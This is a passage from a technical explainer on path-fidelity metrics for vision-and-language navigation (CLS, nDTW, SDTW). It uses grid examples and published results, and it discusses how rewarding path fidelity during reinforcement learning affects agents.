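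Agent A, which kept to the bottom row, stood on the first and last of the reference path's 7 points. It came within 2 m of the points halfway up each side, and within 4 m of the three points across the top. Its coverage is therefore

$$PC = \frac{2(1) + 2(0.513) + 3(0.264)}{7} = 0.545.$$

The reference path is 12 m long, so the expected length for that coverage is 0.545 × 12 = 6.54 m. A walked 4 m, which is 2.54 m too short, so its length score is 6.54 / (6.54 + 2.54) = 0.72. Multiplying coverage by length score gives a CLS of 0.39.

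Agent B stood on every point and walked exactly 12 m, so all its terms are 1.

Agent C, which stopped at the top right corner after 8 m, reached five of the seven points. The closest it got to the sixth was 2 m, and the closest it got to the seventh, the goal, was 4 m. Its coverage is (5 + 0.513 + 0.264) / 7 = 0.825, which gives an expected length of 9.90 m. C walked 1.90 m less than that, so its length score is 9.90 / (9.90 + 1.90) = 0.84, and its CLS is 0.69.

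| Agent | Reached the goal | SPL | SED | Coverage | Expected length | Length score | CLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.545 | 6.54 m | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| B | yes | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 12 m | 1 | 1 |
| C | no | 0 | 0 | 0.825 | 9.90 m | 0.84 | 0.69 |

CLS puts B first, as a path measure should. It also ranks C, which never reached the goal, well above A, which did, because CLS has no term for success and the goal is just one of the seven points in the average. Whether C should rank above A depends on whether the person giving the directions wanted, for example, a tour of the top row or a parcel delivered to the goal.

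The same conflict arises in real results. *Memory-Maze* tested two versions of its navigation system on a university route, using directions that people had spoken while thinking aloud. One version reached the goal in 20% of trials and had a CLS of 0.56. The other reached it in 30% but had a CLS of 0.49. Which version ranks higher therefore depends on the measure used.

A score of 0.39 for A may also look high for an agent that disregarded its instruction. CLS is always above zero, because every agent is within some finite distance of every point on the reference path. An agent that stays at the start of the grid has a coverage of 0.38 and a CLS of 0.19. Jain and colleagues found that random walks had a mean CLS of 29.0% in R2R's unfamiliar validation buildings, though few of them succeeded. On R4R the mean was 22.3%, so a CLS of 35% there is about 13 points above the mean for random walks.

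The grid also provides a test of how well the length score discourages wandering. An agent could sweep the whole floor row by row, going right along the bottom, left along the middle and right along the top. It would pass all nine points in 16 m, so its coverage would be 1, its length score 12/16, and its CLS 0.75. That is higher than the CLS of agent C, which followed the instructions for two thirds of the route. The sweep scores this well only because the floor is so small. In a typical R2R building, visiting every viewpoint takes at least about 260 m, so for a 20 m route, such a tour would have a length score below 0.08.

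### Walking beside the route

CLS was meant to be lenient towards a path that runs close to the reference path without touching it. It is more lenient than SED, but it penalizes such a path twice, once for lower coverage and again through the expected length. The expected length falls with coverage, as if any shortfall meant that the agent had skipped part of the route. An agent that walks the full distance slightly to one side is therefore scored as if it had walked too far. If its path is exactly as long as the reference path, the length score equals the coverage, so CLS is the square of the coverage.

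In this example, a straight 10 m route runs through an open hall, with a reference point every 2 m and the usual 3 m radius. Agent D passes 1 m from each of the four middle points and stops exactly on the goal. Agent E follows the route exactly but stops after 6 m.

| Agent | Coverage | Expected length | Distance walked | Length score | CLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.81 | 8.1 m | 10.5 m | 0.77 | 0.63 |
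| E | 0.80 | 8.0 m | 6 m | 0.80 | 0.64 |

E scores slightly higher than D, although most people would say that D followed the directions and E did not. The formula sets D's expected path length at 8.1 m, even though the goal is 10 m away. On R2R's navigation graph this seldom matters much, because viewpoints are far apart and an agent is usually either on the described route or well off it. It matters more in environments where an agent can stand anywhere.

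CLS also takes some preparation to use without a navigation graph. Before computing it, *Memory-Maze* divided its corridors into 50 cm squares and mapped both the agent's path and the reference path onto them.

Researchers still report CLS, usually with normalized dynamic time warping (nDTW). *DV-VLN* (2026) uses both on RxR, and *3D Gaussian Map with Open-Set Semantic Grouping for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) uses both on R4R. The choice between them can change which agent looks better. In the earlier results that the second paper lists for unfamiliar buildings, the agent SSM beats the agent RelGraph on CLS, 53% to 41%, but trails it on nDTW, 39% to 47%.

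### Routes that visit a point twice

Jain and colleagues say that CLS has all five properties, but that it has a unique optimum only if the agent starts where the reference path starts and the reference path is acyclic, meaning that it never revisits a point. The agent nearly always meets the first condition.

For example, an instruction sends an agent 6 m down a hall to an exit, then 4 m back to a bedroom door it passed on the way. The agent instead walks to the exit and continues 4 m beyond it. It has passed every point on the reference path, including the bedroom door, and walked the expected 10 m, so its CLS is 1 even though it stops 8 m from the goal. Coverage counts the bedroom door twice because the route visits it twice, but one pass by the agent satisfies both visits.

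R4R can contain such routes because the second of its two joined paths may retrace the first. Ilharco and colleagues note that some R4R paths return to their starting point, and an agent that walks such a loop backwards can also score 1. RxR avoids the problem because none of its routes enters the same room twice.

However, the condition is not quite strong enough. On the grid, a reference path from (0,0) through (0,2) and (2,2) to (2,0) visits no point twice. An agent that goes around the square the other way, through (2,0) and (2,2) to (0,2), visits the same four points and walks the same 6 m. It scores a perfect 1, although it passed the goal first and visited every point after the start in reverse order.

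## How does dynamic time warping score a path?

CLS ignores order because it credits each reference point separately, no matter when the agent came nearest to it. Dynamic time warping (DTW) instead matches two sequences from beginning to end. It was used in speech research long before navigation research. To recognise a spoken word, a program can cut the recording into short slices and compare them with slices of a stored example. Comparing them one by one fails if the speaker draws out a vowel, because everything after the vowel is out of step. DTW lets one slice match several neighbouring slices in the other recording, so the long vowel matches the short one and the following consonants line up again.

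Ku and colleagues used dynamic time warping to align transcripts when they built RxR. A speech recogniser produced a rough transcript of each spoken instruction, with a time for every word. Aligning it with the speaker's own typed version gave each typed word a time, and therefore a place on the route.

At a NeurIPS workshop in 2019, Ilharco and colleagues proposed using DTW to score the walks themselves. A walk is a sequence of positions, and the distance between two positions replaces the difference between two sounds.

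### Matching two walks in order

Let the reference path $R$ have points $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ and the agent's path $P$ have points $p_1, \ldots, p_m$. An alignment is a list of pairs, each with one point from either path, that follows two rules:

- The list begins with the two starting points and finishes with the two end points.
- Each new pair moves one point forward on the reference path, on the agent's path, or on both.

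No point can therefore drop out, and the matching never goes backwards, but a point may appear in several pairs in a row. The cost of an alignment is the sum of the distances within its pairs, and DTW is the lowest cost that any permitted alignment $W$ can achieve:

$$DTW(R, P) = \min_{W}\sum_{(i,j)\in W} d(r_i, p_j).$$

Trying every alignment quickly becomes impractical. The reference path on the nine-point grid has 7 points, which allows 85 alignments with agent A's 3 points and 8,989 with agent B's 7. A program avoids the search by filling in a table. The entry $C_{i,j}$ is the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ reference points with the first $j$ points of the agent's path:

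$$C_{i,j} = d(r_i, p_j) + \min\left(C_{i-1,j},\ C_{i,j-1},\ C_{i-1,j-1}\right).$$

The program sets $C_{0,0}$ to 0 and every other entry with a zero index to infinity, which forces the alignment to begin at the two starting points. For agent A, which walked straight along the bottom row, the table looks like this, in metres:

| Reference point | A at (0,0) | A at (2,0) | A at (4,0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
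| (0,0) | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| (0,2) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| (0,4) | 6.0 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| (2,4) | 10.5 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| (4,4) | 16.1 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| (4,2) | 20.6 | 17.3 | 16.0 |
| (4,0) | 24.6 | 19.3 | 16.0 |

The middle entry in the row for (2,4) is 10.0, which is the 4 m between the two points plus 6.0, the smallest of the three neighbouring entries (above, left, and diagonally above left). The bottom right entry is the dynamic time warping distance between the two paths, 16 m. The alignment that gives this total pairs A's start with the three points on the left side, at distances of 0, 2 and 4 m; A's midpoint with the middle of the top side, 4 m away; and A's last point with the three points on the right side, at 4, 2 and 0 m.

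The time and memory needed grow with the number of cells, $n \times m$. Agent A needs 21 cells, and two paths of 60 points each need 3,600, which a computer fills almost instantly. For very long paths, Ilharco and colleagues point to an approximate version whose time and memory grow only in proportion to the length of the paths.

### From a total cost to a score

A raw total of 16 m is hard to interpret, since a longer route has more pairs and so tends to have a higher total. Normalized dynamic time warping (nDTW) divides the total by the number of reference points, $|R|$, and by the success radius, $d_{th}$, then takes a negative exponential:

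$$nDTW(R, P) = \exp\left(-\frac{DTW(R, P)}{|R|\cdot d_{th}}\right).$$

The score is 1 if the agent visits exactly the reference points in order, even if it pauses at one of them. The score falls towards 0 as the total distance between matched points on the two paths grows.

CLS uses the same exponential but applies it to each reference point before averaging, so missing one of seven points lowers coverage by at most a seventh, however far away the agent was. nDTW sums the distances before applying the exponential, so a single long detour can bring the score close to zero.

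On the grid, $|R| \cdot d_{th}$ is 7 × 3 = 21. Agent A's score is exp(−16/21) = 0.47. Agent B followed the whole route, so its cost is 0 and its score is 1. Agent C matched the first five points exactly, but its stopping place must also pair with the last two points, which are 2 m and 4 m away, so its cost is 6 m and its score is exp(−6/21) = 0.75.

C did not reach the goal, however. To require both the right route and the right destination, Ilharco and colleagues defined SDTW, which equals nDTW for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one:

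$$SDTW(R, P) = S \cdot nDTW(R, P).$$

$S$ marks success, as in SPL. Researchers average both measures over episodes and usually report them as percentages. All the scores for the three agents are now available:

| Measure | A: shortcut | B: whole route | C: stopped early | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation error | 0 m | 0 m | 4 m | Stopping near the goal |
| Success | 1 | 1 | 0 | Stopping within 3 m of the goal |
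| Oracle success | 1 | 1 | 0 | Coming within 3 m of the goal at any time |
| SPL | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | Reaching the goal by the shortest way |
| SED (by moves) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Reaching the goal with the same moves as the reference |
| CLS | 0.39 | 1 | 0.69 | Passing near every reference point, in any order, without extra walking |
| nDTW | 0.47 | 1 | 0.75 | Keeping near the reference points in the right order |
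| SDTW | 0.47 | 1 | 0 | The same, but only if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal |

The choice between nDTW and SDTW decides whether A or C comes second. Ilharco and colleagues note that nDTW already gives weight to the goal, because the two end points must pair. But the weight is small on a long route. An agent that follows a 40 m route with a point every 2 m, and stops 4 m short, has an nDTW of 0.91 and an SDTW of 0. Both scores are correct, but each alone would give a reader quite a different idea of the walk.

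nDTW also corrects an odd result from CLS. In the open hall, CLS put agent E, which gave up after 6 m, slightly ahead of agent D, which walked the whole way about a metre to one side. Their nDTW scores are 0.80 for D and 0.72 for E, since DTW charges D only for the metre at each of the four middle points.

In practice, scores fall well inside the range from 0 to 1. In *RxR*, the announcement of that dataset, Ku and Anderson (2021) report that people who followed the spoken instructions averaged an nDTW of 79.5%, which corresponds to a DTW distance of about 0.7 m per reference point. They attribute the shortfall to natural variation between similar paths. Random walks score 15.4% on the same test set, while on R2R, Ku and colleagues measured 27.6% for random walks in unfamiliar buildings. The program that takes one correct step and then goes straight scores 52.6% on R2R and 25.9% on RxR.

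### Walking the loop backwards

Suppose an instruction describes a route around the grid's outer ring, going up the left side, across the top, down the right side and back along the bottom to the start. The route is 16 m long and has nine points, counting the start twice. The agent instead starts along the bottom row and walks the ring in the opposite direction. It visits every reference point and walks exactly 16 m, so its CLS is a perfect 1.0.

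DTW must match the points of both walks in order. When the agent should be at the top left corner, it is at the bottom right. If the agent can move only between neighbouring points, as on a navigation graph, the best alignment has a total distance of 28 m. The divisor is 9 × 3 = 27, so nDTW is exp(−28/27) = 0.35.

Ilharco and colleagues describe an errand where order matters: collect the newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that makes the round trip in reverse passes the bedroom before it has the newspaper.

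SPL is 0 on this route even for an agent that follows the instruction perfectly, because the start and the goal coincide. An agent that never moves still counts as successful, because it is already at the goal. Its nDTW is 0.31, not far below the backwards walker's 0.35. Each agent's SDTW equals its nDTW because both episodes count as successes.

*SatNav* (2026), a drone benchmark, makes two changes to handle episodes whose start may coincide with the goal. The drone must fly more than 20 m from the start before a return can count as a success, so a motionless drone fails. The SPL formula also uses the length of the reference path instead of the shortest distance, which is zero when the start and goal coincide. But a drone that flew the loop backwards would still get full marks, since neither change checks the direction of travel.

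Order also matters on routes that are not loops. An agent that swept the grid row by row had a CLS of 0.75 on the original 12 m route, above agent C's 0.69. But its alignment cost is 18 m, which gives it an nDTW of 0.42, below C's 0.75.

### How many points to record

Ilharco and colleagues say that nDTW is insensitive to changes in the density of points, but the formula only partly supports this. It divides by the number of reference points, which corrects for a denser reference path, but it doesn't correct for the number of points on the agent's path. Every extra position the agent records must be paired with a reference point, and each pair adds its distance to the total.

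This seldom matters on R2R's navigation graph, where both paths consist of the same widely spaced viewpoints. It can matter a great deal in a continuous environment. Google's *RxR-Habitat Competition*, which ran from 2021 to 2023, standardised moves of 0.25 m and turns of 30 degrees, and entrants uploaded their agents' paths as lists of coordinates. The three walks on the grid show what such short steps can do to the score when only the spacing of the points changes:

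| Reference points | Agent's points | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| every 2 m | every 2 m | 0.47 | 1 | 0.75 |
| every 0.25 m | every 0.25 m | 0.42 | 1 | 0.79 |
| every 0.25 m | every 2 m | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| every 2 m | every 0.25 m | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

If both paths have the same spacing, the scores hardly change. But if the reference path is sparse and the agent's path is densely recorded, agent B's score drops from 1 to 0.32 even though it never leaves the reference path. B records seven positions between each pair of neighboring reference points, which are 2 m apart. The distances from those seven positions to the nearer reference point add up to 4 m, so the six stretches total 24 m. Agent C now scores higher than B only because it stopped sooner and recorded fewer positions.

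Turning on the spot has a similar effect if the record includes a position after every action. An agent that turns full circle in twelve 30-degree steps, standing 1 m from the nearest reference point, can add 12 m to its DTW distance. With seven reference points, that multiplies its score by 0.56. Recording both paths at equal spacing and deleting repeated positions before scoring fixes this, and researchers who report nDTW in a continuous environment should say whether they did so.

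The divisor can be misread. Ilharco and colleagues define $|R|$ as the number of reference points, but the survey by Wang and colleagues and *P³Nav* (2026), a paper on an indoor agent, both describe it as the length of the reference trajectory. A programmer could reasonably take that to mean length in metres, which would make Agent A's score exp(−16/36) = 0.64 instead of 0.47.

### Which distance, and how large a radius

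Dynamic time warping (DTW) works with any measure of distance between two points. Ilharco and colleagues use the shortest route along the navigation graph if the environment has one, and suggest straight-line distance for spaces without obstacles. For continuous buildings, they propose covering the floor with a grid, computing the walking distances between grid points once, and looking up the distance between the nearest grid points during scoring.

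Measuring straight across the open floor instead of along the grid lines lowers the reversed loop's DTW distance from 28 m to 22.6 m and raises its nDTW from 0.35 to 0.43. The scores of A, B and C don't change.

Walls make a larger difference. For example, two parallel corridors might be 10 m long, 1 m apart and connected only at their ends. The reference path runs down one, and the agent walks down the other, then crosses to the goal. With a point every 2 m, straight-line distances give an nDTW of 0.80, the same as for agent D in the open hall. With walking distances, the four middle points of one path are 5 or 9 m from their counterparts on the other, and nDTW falls to 0.21. The lower score makes more sense if the instruction named the corridor.

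The success radius sets how fast nDTW falls, and researchers choose it for reasons largely unrelated to paths. Agent A's score of 0.47 would become 0.003 with the 0.4 m radius that the 2018 working group suggested for its indoor tests, and 0.89 with a radius of 20 m. Enlarging a building and its radius by the same factor doesn't change the score, as Ilharco and colleagues intended when they normalized it. But if two benchmarks use similar spaces and different radii, their scores aren't comparable.

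SDTW also uses the radius to define success, so an agent that stops outside it scores 0. Widening the radius from 3 m to 5 m turns agent C's stop into a success and raises its SDTW from 0 to 0.84.

Success radii vary most among drone benchmarks. *DreamFly* (2026) counts a stop within 20 m of the target as a success, while *AirGroundVLN* (2026) requires 5 m. *KinoUAV* (2026) uses 6 m for success but 20 m for oracle success, so the gap between the two rates reflects the different radii as well as bad stopping decisions. Two drone papers that report nDTW replace the usual indoor radius in its formula. *ActiveFly-Bench* (2026) uses a scale factor η and *AeroSkill* (2026) uses a distance scale that depends on the benchmark, so an nDTW score from either paper means little without the value of its scale.

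### Which measures researchers adopted

Ilharco and colleagues hoped researchers would adopt SDTW as "a single summary measure" for future work and leaderboards, but researchers did not do so even on RxR, the dataset most favourable to it. Ku, who had co-written the SDTW proposal, and his colleagues focused on both nDTW and SDTW because many RxR routes approach the goal indirectly. When Ku and Anderson announced the public competition, they compared agents by nDTW alone, on which the best model scored 41.5% and people scored 79.5%.

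Researchers still score R2R by its older measures, success rate and SPL. In *CLEAR*, Li, Tan and Bansal (2022) name these as the main measures for R2R, and nDTW and SDTW as the main measures for RxR. *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success and SPL on R2R without any path-fidelity measure, and adds nDTW and SDTW only for RxR. Wang and colleagues give formulas for all four measures in their 2026 survey, but they call SPL "a key metric" and chart progress on R2R and R2R-CE by success rate and SPL.

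Even on RxR, the choice of measure changes which agent leads. Gao and colleagues list these results for unfamiliar validation buildings, along with those of other agents:

| Agent | Success rate | nDTW | SDTW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EnvEdit | 62.8% | 68.5% | 54.6% |
| BEVBert | 64.1% | 63.9% | 52.6% |
| Gao and colleagues' agent | 65.2% | 65.6% | 53.5% |

The paper compares its new agent with BEVBert, and the new agent does better on all three measures. EnvEdit reaches the goal less often than either agent but does better than both on the two measures that RxR's creators prioritize.

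Dividing SDTW by the success rate gives the average nDTW of the successful walks. It is 0.82 for the new agent and BEVBert, 0.87 for EnvEdit, and between 0.81 and 0.83, depending on the language, for the people Ku and colleagues tested. So when these agents reach the goal, they follow the reference path about as closely as people do, although they probably succeed more often on easier routes. Most of the remaining difference in SDTW comes from how often they reach the goal.

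Newer benchmarks have not moved towards path measures. *VLNVerse* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers 263 new simulated homes and a task with detailed step-by-step instructions, but its main comparison of trained agents uses success rate, SPL and navigation error. Some of the other tables include nDTW, but none include SDTW. nDTW is also used for a task in which the instruction describes only the target. The reference path for that task is a collision-free route from the start to the target, found by a planning program. The agent was never told to take that route, so the score measures efficiency more than instruction following.

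Drone navigation papers emphasize endpoint measures over path similarity. The survey *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026) calls success rate "the most fundamental metric", and *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) singles out success rate and SPL. *DreamFly*, *KinoUAV*, *AirGroundVLN* and *SatNav* define measures of arrival and efficiency but none of path similarity. *PAWN* (2026) lists nDTW last, after navigation error, success, oracle success and SPL.

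*AeroSkill* combines nDTW with a check on subtasks. One of its test sets divides 200 flights into 697 subtasks, and a flight succeeds only if the drone completes every subtask it requires. Reference paths in that set average 34 m, and the longest is 205 m. Scoring each subtask can show where a long flight went wrong, which an average over the whole path cannot, but someone first has to divide each instruction into subtasks.

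## Does rewarding path fidelity make agents follow instructions more closely?

Researchers can also use a path measure to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. If the reward counts only progress towards the goal, an agent gains nothing by going through the kitchen when a hallway door leads to the same bedroom. Agents trained with this kind of reward are called goal-oriented. Fidelity-oriented agents train with a reward that also counts how closely they match the reference path.

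### Adding CLS to the reward

In the paper that introduced CLS, Jain and colleagues rebuilt an existing agent, Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching (RCM), and trained two versions. Both first learned to copy recorded routes. The goal-oriented version then earned a reward for every metre it moved closer to the goal, and one point for a successful stop. The fidelity-oriented version earned a reward only when it stopped, consisting of one point for success plus its CLS, which lies between 0 and 1.

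The researchers then tested the trained agents with the full instruction, with only its last five tokens (words or punctuation marks), and with no instruction. These are the results on R4R in unfamiliar buildings, where reference paths average 20.2 m:

| Agent | Text at test time | Distance walked | Success rate | SPL | CLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-oriented | full | 32.5 m | 28.6% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
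| Goal-oriented | last five tokens | 29.5 m | 23.4% | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Goal-oriented | none | 34.0 m | 19.0% | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| Fidelity-oriented | full | 28.5 m | 26.1% | 7.7% | 34.6% |
| Fidelity-oriented | last five tokens | 25.5 m | 18.9% | 5.6% | 25.3% |
| Fidelity-oriented | none | 22.8 m | 15.5% | 4.9% | 23.0% |
| Random walk | none | 23.6 m | 13.8% | 2.2% | 22.3% |

With full instructions, the fidelity-oriented agent's CLS was 14 points higher than the goal-oriented agent's, but its success rate and SPL were each 2.5 points lower. Cutting the instructions to their last five tokens lowered the fidelity-oriented agent's CLS by 9 points and left the goal-oriented agent's unchanged. The goal-oriented agent reached the goal less often without the earlier text, so it was using some of those words to find the goal, though apparently not to stay on the route. When Jain and colleagues gave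 the agents instructions for other routes, the results resembled those with no text, so the unusual length of the shortened input does not explain the drop.

On R2R, the two agents behaved similarly. The goal-oriented agent's success rate fell from 41.1% with full instructions to 22.2% with only the last five tokens and 13.0% with no instructions. The fidelity-oriented agent's fell from 40.8% to 23.2% and 14.3%. For both agents, the last five tokens provided about a third of the gain from full instructions, probably because instructions usually end by describing where to stop.

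### How much of the gain was path length?

In the R4R results, the random walk and the fidelity-oriented agent with no instructions both had a higher CLS than the goal-oriented agent with full instructions. This looks odd, because neither of the first two could have been following the directions.

The goal-oriented agent's long walks explain most of this. When an agent walks further than CLS expects, the formula reduces to

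$$CLS = PC^2\cdot\frac{PL(R)}{PL(P)},$$

where $PC$ is coverage, $PL(R)$ is the length of the reference path and $PL(P)$ is the distance walked. Putting the published averages into this formula gives a rough estimate of coverage for each agent. With full instructions, it comes to about 57% for the goal-oriented agent and 70% for the fidelity-oriented one. Without instructions, the estimates are 54% and 51%, and the random walk also gets 51%. The random walk thus probably scored higher than the goal-oriented agent because it was 9 m shorter, although it kept less close to the route.

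By the same estimate, if the goal-oriented agent had kept its coverage but walked only 28.5 m, its CLS would have been about 23%. Path length would account for about 3 of the 14 points. The calculation treats every walk as average, so a few very long walks could distort it.

Comparing each agent with and without instructions gives better evidence that language contributed. Full instructions raised the fidelity-oriented agent's CLS by 11.6 points and the goal-oriented agent's by only 3.0. The fidelity-oriented agent also walked almost 6 m further with instructions, so shorter walks can't explain its improvement.

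Some of the gap between the agents may instead arise because the goal reward made its agent follow paths less closely. Jain and colleagues also tested a version of Fried and colleagues' follower, trained only to copy routes. It scored 29.6% on CLS, 9 points above the goal-oriented agent and 5 below the fidelity-oriented one. The follower is a different program, so this comparison is only suggestive.

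### Rewarding gains in nDTW

Ilharco and colleagues ran a similar experiment with nDTW, which matches the two paths in order. Their fidelity-oriented agent earned a reward after each move in proportion to how much the move raised its nDTW. If it stopped successfully, it earned a further reward that was larger the closer it was to the goal. The goal-oriented agent earned a reward for getting closer at each move, then gained one point for success or lost one for failure. Both agents therefore got feedback throughout the walk, whereas in the CLS experiment only the goal-oriented agent did. These are the results in unfamiliar buildings:

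| Dataset | Agent | Success rate | SPL | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2R | Random walk | 5.1% | 3.3% | 29.0% | 27.9% | 3.6% |
| R2R | Goal-oriented | 43.7% | 38.4% | 53.5% | 54.4% | 36.1% |
| R2R | Fidelity-oriented | 44.4% | 41.4% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 38.3% |
| R4R | Random walk | 13.7% | 2.2% | 22.3% | 18.5% | 4.1% |
| R4R | Goal-oriented | 28.7% | 15.0% | 33.4% | 26.9% | 11.4% |
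| R4R | Fidelity-oriented | 28.5% | 21.4% | 35.4% | 30.4% | 12.6% |

The nDTW reward improved every path measure with almost no loss in success. But the gain in nDTW was no larger on R4R than on R2R, where the described route is always the shortest one. If the agent had mainly learned to choose the described route over a shortcut, the reward should have helped more on R4R. It may have done more to reduce wandering, which lowers nDTW on either dataset. Ilharco and colleagues similarly attribute the 6-point rise in SPL on R4R to walks closer in length to the reference paths, and say the rise is not a sign of fidelity.

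The gap in CLS on R4R was only 2 points here, compared with 14 in the earlier experiment. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *BabyWalk*, trained goal-oriented and CLS-rewarded versions of RCM again, as comparisons for an agent of their own:

| Implementation | Goal-oriented, CLS on R4R | Fidelity-oriented, CLS on R4R | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues | 20.4% | 34.6% | 14.2 |
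| Ilharco and colleagues | 33.4% | 35.4% | 2.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 36.3% | 39.2% | 2.9 |

The fidelity-oriented agents score within 5 points of each other, but the goal-oriented ones differ by 16. The large original gap therefore comes largely from one goal-oriented agent that did unusually badly. A difference of 2 or 3 points is a better estimate of the effect of rewarding fidelity.

Another problem is that an agent trained on a measure should score well on it, whether or not it has learned what the measure was meant to capture. Zhu and colleagues provide a check, because they scored their agent before and after training it with a CLS reward. Its CLS on R4R rose from 27.9% to 45.5%, but its SDTW, which the reward did not include, rose only from 11.1% to 13.6%, and its success rate hardly changed.

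They also tested the two R4R-trained RCM agents on other datasets. On routes made by joining four R2R routes, the CLS-rewarded agent again had the higher CLS, 34.6% against 27.6%. On the shorter R2R routes, its CLS was lower, 34.3% against 44.2%, even though it reached the goal more often. The CLS reward may have taught it the approximate length of R4R routes, which is too long for R2R.

### Steering an agent back to its route

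Raychaudhuri and colleagues changed the actions an agent learns to imitate, not how it is rewarded. During training in R2R-CE, a program with access to the map supplies the action to imitate at every step, even after the agent has strayed. Normally that action follows the shortest path to the goal. If an agent told to go through the kitchen wanders into the hallway, the program may direct it through the hallway door to the bedroom, which contradicts the instruction. Raychaudhuri and colleagues instead had the program direct the agent to the nearest point on the described path.

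| Training | Success rate | SPL | nDTW | SDTW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards the goal | 29% | 27% | 50% | 24% |
| Back to the described path | 35% | 31% | 54% | 29% |

These figures are for unfamiliar validation buildings. The gains were largest where the described path differs from the shortest one, but only about 6% of episodes have such routes, too few to explain much of a 6-point rise in success. The two programs correct an agent that has strayed differently even when the described route is the shortest one. The agent may learn more about recovering from mistakes when the corrections take it back to places that the text describes. On the test set, however, the two agents succeeded equally often.

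The spacing of the points on the path made little difference to success, which stayed between 32% and 35% whether Raychaudhuri and colleagues used two points per route or one every 0.25 m. Mixing the two kinds of correction worked no better than using the described path alone.

RxR should be a better test because its routes are less direct. On its English instructions in unfamiliar buildings, steering towards the path raised nDTW from 36% to 37% or 38%, depending on the spacing of the points. But these agents skipped the second stage of training and walked only 4 to 5 m on average, while the dataset's routes average about 15 m. They succeeded in at most 10% of episodes, and in most episodes they can't have gone far enough for the choice of route to matter.

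### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning was common on the navigation graph but required a lot of computation in continuous environments. Several recent agents use it there as a final training stage, after learning to imitate recorded routes. Many use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the agent attempts the same instruction several times and training reinforces the attempts whose reward is above the group's average.

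Most of these rewards ignore the shape of the path. *SimpleVLN* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives one point for stopping within 3 m of the goal and nothing otherwise. *Seek Before You Move* (2026) gives a successful walk one point plus a fifth of its SPL, and subtracts half a point for a failure. *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) includes SPL in the reward to encourage shorter paths once an agent can reach the goal. *ActiveVLN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rewards success, adjusted for the remaining distance. Its printed formula gives a larger reward for stopping farther away, but the paper's explanation describes the opposite, so the formula is probably a mistake. *ActiveVLN* does use the reference path to save computing time, by ending any practice walk that becomes more than twice as long as that path.

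*ETP-R1* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a different reward for each dataset. On R2R-CE, the reward uses success, SPL and the final distance to the goal. On RxR-CE, it replaces success and SPL with nDTW, SDTW and a version of SPL based on the length of the reference path, because ordinary SPL would encourage shortcuts. The modified SPL still scores a shortcut as highly as the described route, so only the two DTW terms favor following the route. After this training, success on RxR-CE rose from 58.3% to 59.9% and nDTW from 63.8% to 65.3%. The paper does not compare this reward with one based on success alone.

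Path measures are also awkward to use as rewards during a walk. *MATCH* (Ye, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that nDTW measures how well two whole paths align, not how far the agent has got. On the nine-point grid, agent B follows the reference path exactly in six moves of 2 m each. If the program recalculates nDTW after every move, the first move adds 0.12, the second only 0.03 and the third 0.18, although each covers the same distance along the route.

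*MATCH* divides the reference path into short cells and matches them in order to the agent's forward moves. A move earns full credit within 0.5 m of a cell, less credit farther away, and none at 2.5 m or if it goes against the direction of the route. The agent's planner earns credit for each additional metre of route covered and loses credit if the agent stops short of the point the planner chose. When the walk ends, the planner also receives the sum of success, SPL and nDTW.

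Each metre of route covered offsets one metre by which the agent misses its chosen point, so the planner gains little from points that the agent can't reach or points so close that they add hardly any coverage. Feedback during the walk can help even when it concerns only the goal. In *ZeroVLN* (2026), removing a reward for first arriving near the goal severely reduced performance, particularly oracle success.

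### What direct comparisons found

Zhang and colleagues tested the cost of a path reward directly on R2R-CE. They kept the total weight of the reward constant and shifted part of it from success to nDTW. The last column, calculated from their results, divides SPL by the success rate, which gives the average efficiency of the successful walks:

| Weight of success to nDTW | Success rate | SPL | SPL ÷ success rate |
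| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success only | 48.1% | 40.6% | 0.84 |
| 3 to 1 | 46.3% | 40.1% | 0.87 |
| 2 to 1 | 44.4% | 40.0% | 0.90 |
| 1 to 1 | 44.4% | 40.3% | 0.91 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that too much emphasis on matching the path can stop an agent from reaching the goal. But they do not report nDTW for these agents, so the comparison measures the loss in goal success but not any gain in path fidelity. The last column suggests that path fidelity did improve on successful walks, because they became more direct as the weight on nDTW increased, and on R2R-CE the direct route is nearly always the described one. Some of this could be a selection effect, if the successes that disappeared were on harder routes.

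In the drone study *From Semantic Grounding to Decision Optimization* (2026), adding only a path-compliance term to a basic reward raised the success rate slightly, from 57.4% to 58.9%. Adding only a term for reaching the goal and stopping raised it to 58.2%, and all the terms together raised it to 61.4%.

The most surprising results come from Hong and colleagues, whose reward counts only success. After reinforcement learning, the version of their agent built on Qwen3.5, a general model for images and text, improved its success rate on RxR-CE from 65.6% to 79.2%. Its nDTW rose from 67.8% to 80.3%, about the same as the 79.5% that people average on RxR, though the human figure comes from the navigation graph and a different set of routes. (These figures are for the version with 4 billion parameters.)

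The additional successes can't explain all of that rise in nDTW. 13.6% more walks succeeded, so each newly successful walk would have had to gain 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 to account for the whole rise. Other walks must have moved closer to the reference path too. Hong and colleagues also found that the agent made fewer decisions per walk as training went on, which is consistent with less wandering.

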